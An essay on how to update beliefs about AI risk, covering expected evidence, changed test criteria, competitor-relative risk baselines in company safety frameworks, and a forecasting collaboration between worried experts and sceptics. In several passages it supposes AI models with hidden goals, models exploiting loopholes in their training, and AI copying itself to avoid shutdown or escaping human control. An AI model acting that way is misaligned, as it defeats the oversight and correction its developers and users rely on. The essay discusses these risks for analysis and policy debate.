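A person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky called this "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay, although the mathematics is much older.

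Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 25% chance of being able to complete day-long tasks by a certain date. If success would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 50%, failure must lower it to 10%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20% (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%).

The rule also works in reverse. A sceptic who took comfort every time AI failed at long tasks must become more worried when it succeeds. METR's November results, with time horizons of up to 27 hours, roughly match the success in this example. Anyone who held these views beforehand should now have an estimate of about 50%, unless other evidence has since lowered it.

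People who are alarmed about AI can make the same mistake. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation." Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate the rule. If sabotage would have increased Warren's suspicion, its absence should have reduced it. Likewise, a model's bad behaviour and its good behaviour cannot both be evidence that it is dangerous.

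Good behaviour can still be weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals. A model with such goals has a 90% chance of getting through a year without serious misbehaviour, and a model without them has a 98% chance. A good year then lowers the probability of hidden goals only to 18.7%, while serious misbehaviour raises it to about 56%. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that friendliness is only weak evidence against hidden goals, as long as they count it as some evidence.

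The rule also applies to changes of mind that people can predict. A sceptic might put the risk at 5%, be 80% confident that AI will automate most research within three years, and admit that this would raise their estimate to 20%. Their estimate today should then be at least 16%.

All this assumes that people can put a probability on each outcome. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might or might not have one. We could report 1/6 as the probability of rolling a star that we can support, and 4/6 as the highest possible. Someone who reports such a range should still say in advance which results would move either end of it.

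### When the test was wrong

People often change a criterion because an AI has passed the test without having the ability it was meant to measure. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, but it couldn't hold a conversation or play draughts. Hofstadter had been wrong to think that chess at that level required general intelligence, and dropping it as a test was the right response. He didn't dismiss every later success. In 2023 he said that progress in language models frightened him and had shaken some of his core beliefs.

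A sceptic who discovers a flaw in a test usually can't ignore the result altogether. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has some general ability, and is 70% sure that a test detects exactly that ability. If the test is flawed, AI has a 50% chance of passing whether or not it has the ability.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has the ability | 20% | 59% | 4% |
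| Chance that the test is flawed | 30% | 52% | 21% |

When an AI passes a test, a sceptic should become more doubtful about the test and more confident in the AI's abilities. If the sceptic still puts the chance that the AI has the capability at 20%, they must have considered the test worthless from the beginning, and earlier AI failures on it were no reason for comfort.

Someone who has retired five tests because each turned out to be easier than expected may have been right to retire each one. But the pattern is evidence that they tend to overestimate how hard things are for AI, so they should be less confident that the sixth test is as hard as they expect.

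### Patches that predict something

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied a similar problem in the history of science. In a 1970 essay, he pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one contrary result, and instead protect its core by changing other assumptions. He called a research programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known facts.

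When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to where he had said it would be. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and in 1859 he proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because each gave astronomers a place to look.

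The argument about takeoff has changed in a fairly progressive way. The current version places the feedback loop in a large company's data centres rather than in a machine in a basement. This leads to the prediction that AI will noticeably speed up a company's research before any takeoff, and METR has since found evidence of such a speed-up. That evidence supports only the early part of the argument. Sceptics who said that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness at work also made a checkable prediction, and Naam's comparison with companies' internal data supports them. Todd's scorecard suggests that sceptics who kept expecting progress to level off have done much worse.

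The argument about alien goals has led to fewer successful new predictions. Its supporters sometimes cite models exploiting loopholes in their training, but another reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that researchers had known about this for decades. In a 1998 experiment, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it got a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away.

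Lakatos didn't set a deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, and such a programme can always recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that under a standard with no time limit, no one ever has to give up. A government can set its own limit, because it has to decide by some date anyway.

We can therefore ask three questions about any change of criteria. Did the person announce the change before the result, when they couldn't tailor it to the outcome? Would they apply it to results that hurt their own case? Does the new criterion predict anything that could turn out to be wrong?

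| Change | Announced before the result? | Applied to both sides? | New predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter drops chess as a test, 1996 | No | Yes, he later accepted other evidence | None at the time |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" | Yes, as far as the public record shows | Hard to tell, because the new wording is vague | No, it removed one |
| Anthropic rewrites its research threshold, July 2026 | Only a week before the assessment date | Partly, but most changes made it harder to meet | Yes, it requires a forecast |
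| The AI 2027 forecasters revise their dates | No, but they graded their earlier predictions | Yes, they have moved dates both later and earlier | Yes, with dates |

A change of criteria can still be fair if it fails the first test, because people often notice a flaw in their criteria only when they see a surprising result, as Hofstadter did. But they should then take more care to meet the other two tests.

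For companies, the first test requires a reliable record of what changed. California requires a developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog. Zhu argues that neither is enough, because a company can explain a revision in general terms without identifying each commitment it has weakened. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy would also help, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions, though it didn't for version 3.0, its largest revision.

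### A baseline that moves by itself

A criterion can also change while its wording stays the same. This happens when a developer measures a new model's risk against the models already available, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks allowed for some comparison with competitors. Anthropic's 2023 policy had mentioned it only for an "extreme emergency." By October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that the risk Anthropic added would be "small." OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, but promised to confirm the facts, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

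The reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because an attacker who can already get dangerous advice elsewhere may gain little from one more source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing open models, which anyone can download and run, most strictly when they exceed the best closed models and more lightly when they are well behind. This directs effort to the releases most likely to add danger.

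But small additions accumulate. If every new model raises the existing risk by 10%, the total is 6.7 times as high after 20 releases, even though no developer considered its own addition serious. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. If they used a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, the assessment of the twentieth model would include the whole increase.

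Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model met the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model." If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so neither is essential and neither meets the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could claim that it made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

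The added risk may not be small. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know about the competitor's model or may find it hard to use, and that two models together can be more useful to them than either alone. Accidents tend to rise with the number of users. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the second roughly doubles the chance of an escape. A company also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to think they are weak.

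Open models make the shift permanent because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, although it can withdraw one that it runs on its own servers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns against judging each open release by comparison with the last, which it calls "a slippery slope."

European transport regulators use comparisons more safely. One of their principles requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so each improvement raises the standard for the next. Under the AI companies' clauses, however, one careless developer can lower the standard for the rest. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each could be reckless because it assumed the others would be.

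A moving baseline could also hide a takeoff. If the pace of AI progress rose by 50% every year, it would never double from one year to the next, but after four years it would be about five times as fast. Anthropic's July wording partly reduces this problem by comparing the current pace with one from before AI gave much help.

Even with a fixed baseline, someone still has to add up the risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers usually decide whether each type of risk is acceptable separately, and often have no stated criteria for the total. No single company can add up the risk from the whole industry's models, so this is a natural job for a regulator.

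### When sceptics and worriers compared notes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were experts recommended largely through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

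Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. Their main task was to find events by 2030 that would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

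The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the small fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

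The groups expected different things to happen and would have reacted to them differently. The table gives median answers for some of the most informative questions. Participants estimated the risk if the event happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues used the rule on expected evidence to calculate the risk if it didn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't balance exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worriers / sceptics) | Worriers' risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
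|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

Answering the METR question would bring the groups together more than answering any other, but it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would move them. The worriers' median estimate would barely change if METR made such a finding, but they would be somewhat less worried if METR had not made one by 2030. Each group also cared a great deal about whether the experts it trusted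 would change their minds. Faster near-term economic growth, though often debated, would have made little difference to either group.

The sceptics' low estimates limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%. But several sceptics thought even their own numbers were worrying, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk." The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the worriers gave a 40% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

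Such a small change is less surprising given the outcomes of other disputes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said someone had changed their mind, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* wrote that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. That would be more convincing if superforecasters had a better record on AI.

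The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 questions from its larger 2022 tournament that were settled by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts gave 24.6%. The experts did better on these questions, but accuracy about AI capabilities by 2025 is only modest evidence about extinction by 2100.

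Nearly all of the collaboration's questions run until 2030, so they can't yet show which group was right, but participants have already recorded what they would conclude from each answer. In 2023, the median sceptic agreed to treat the risk as about ten times higher if METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A sceptic who then called such a finding meaningless would have to explain what they had learned since 2023.
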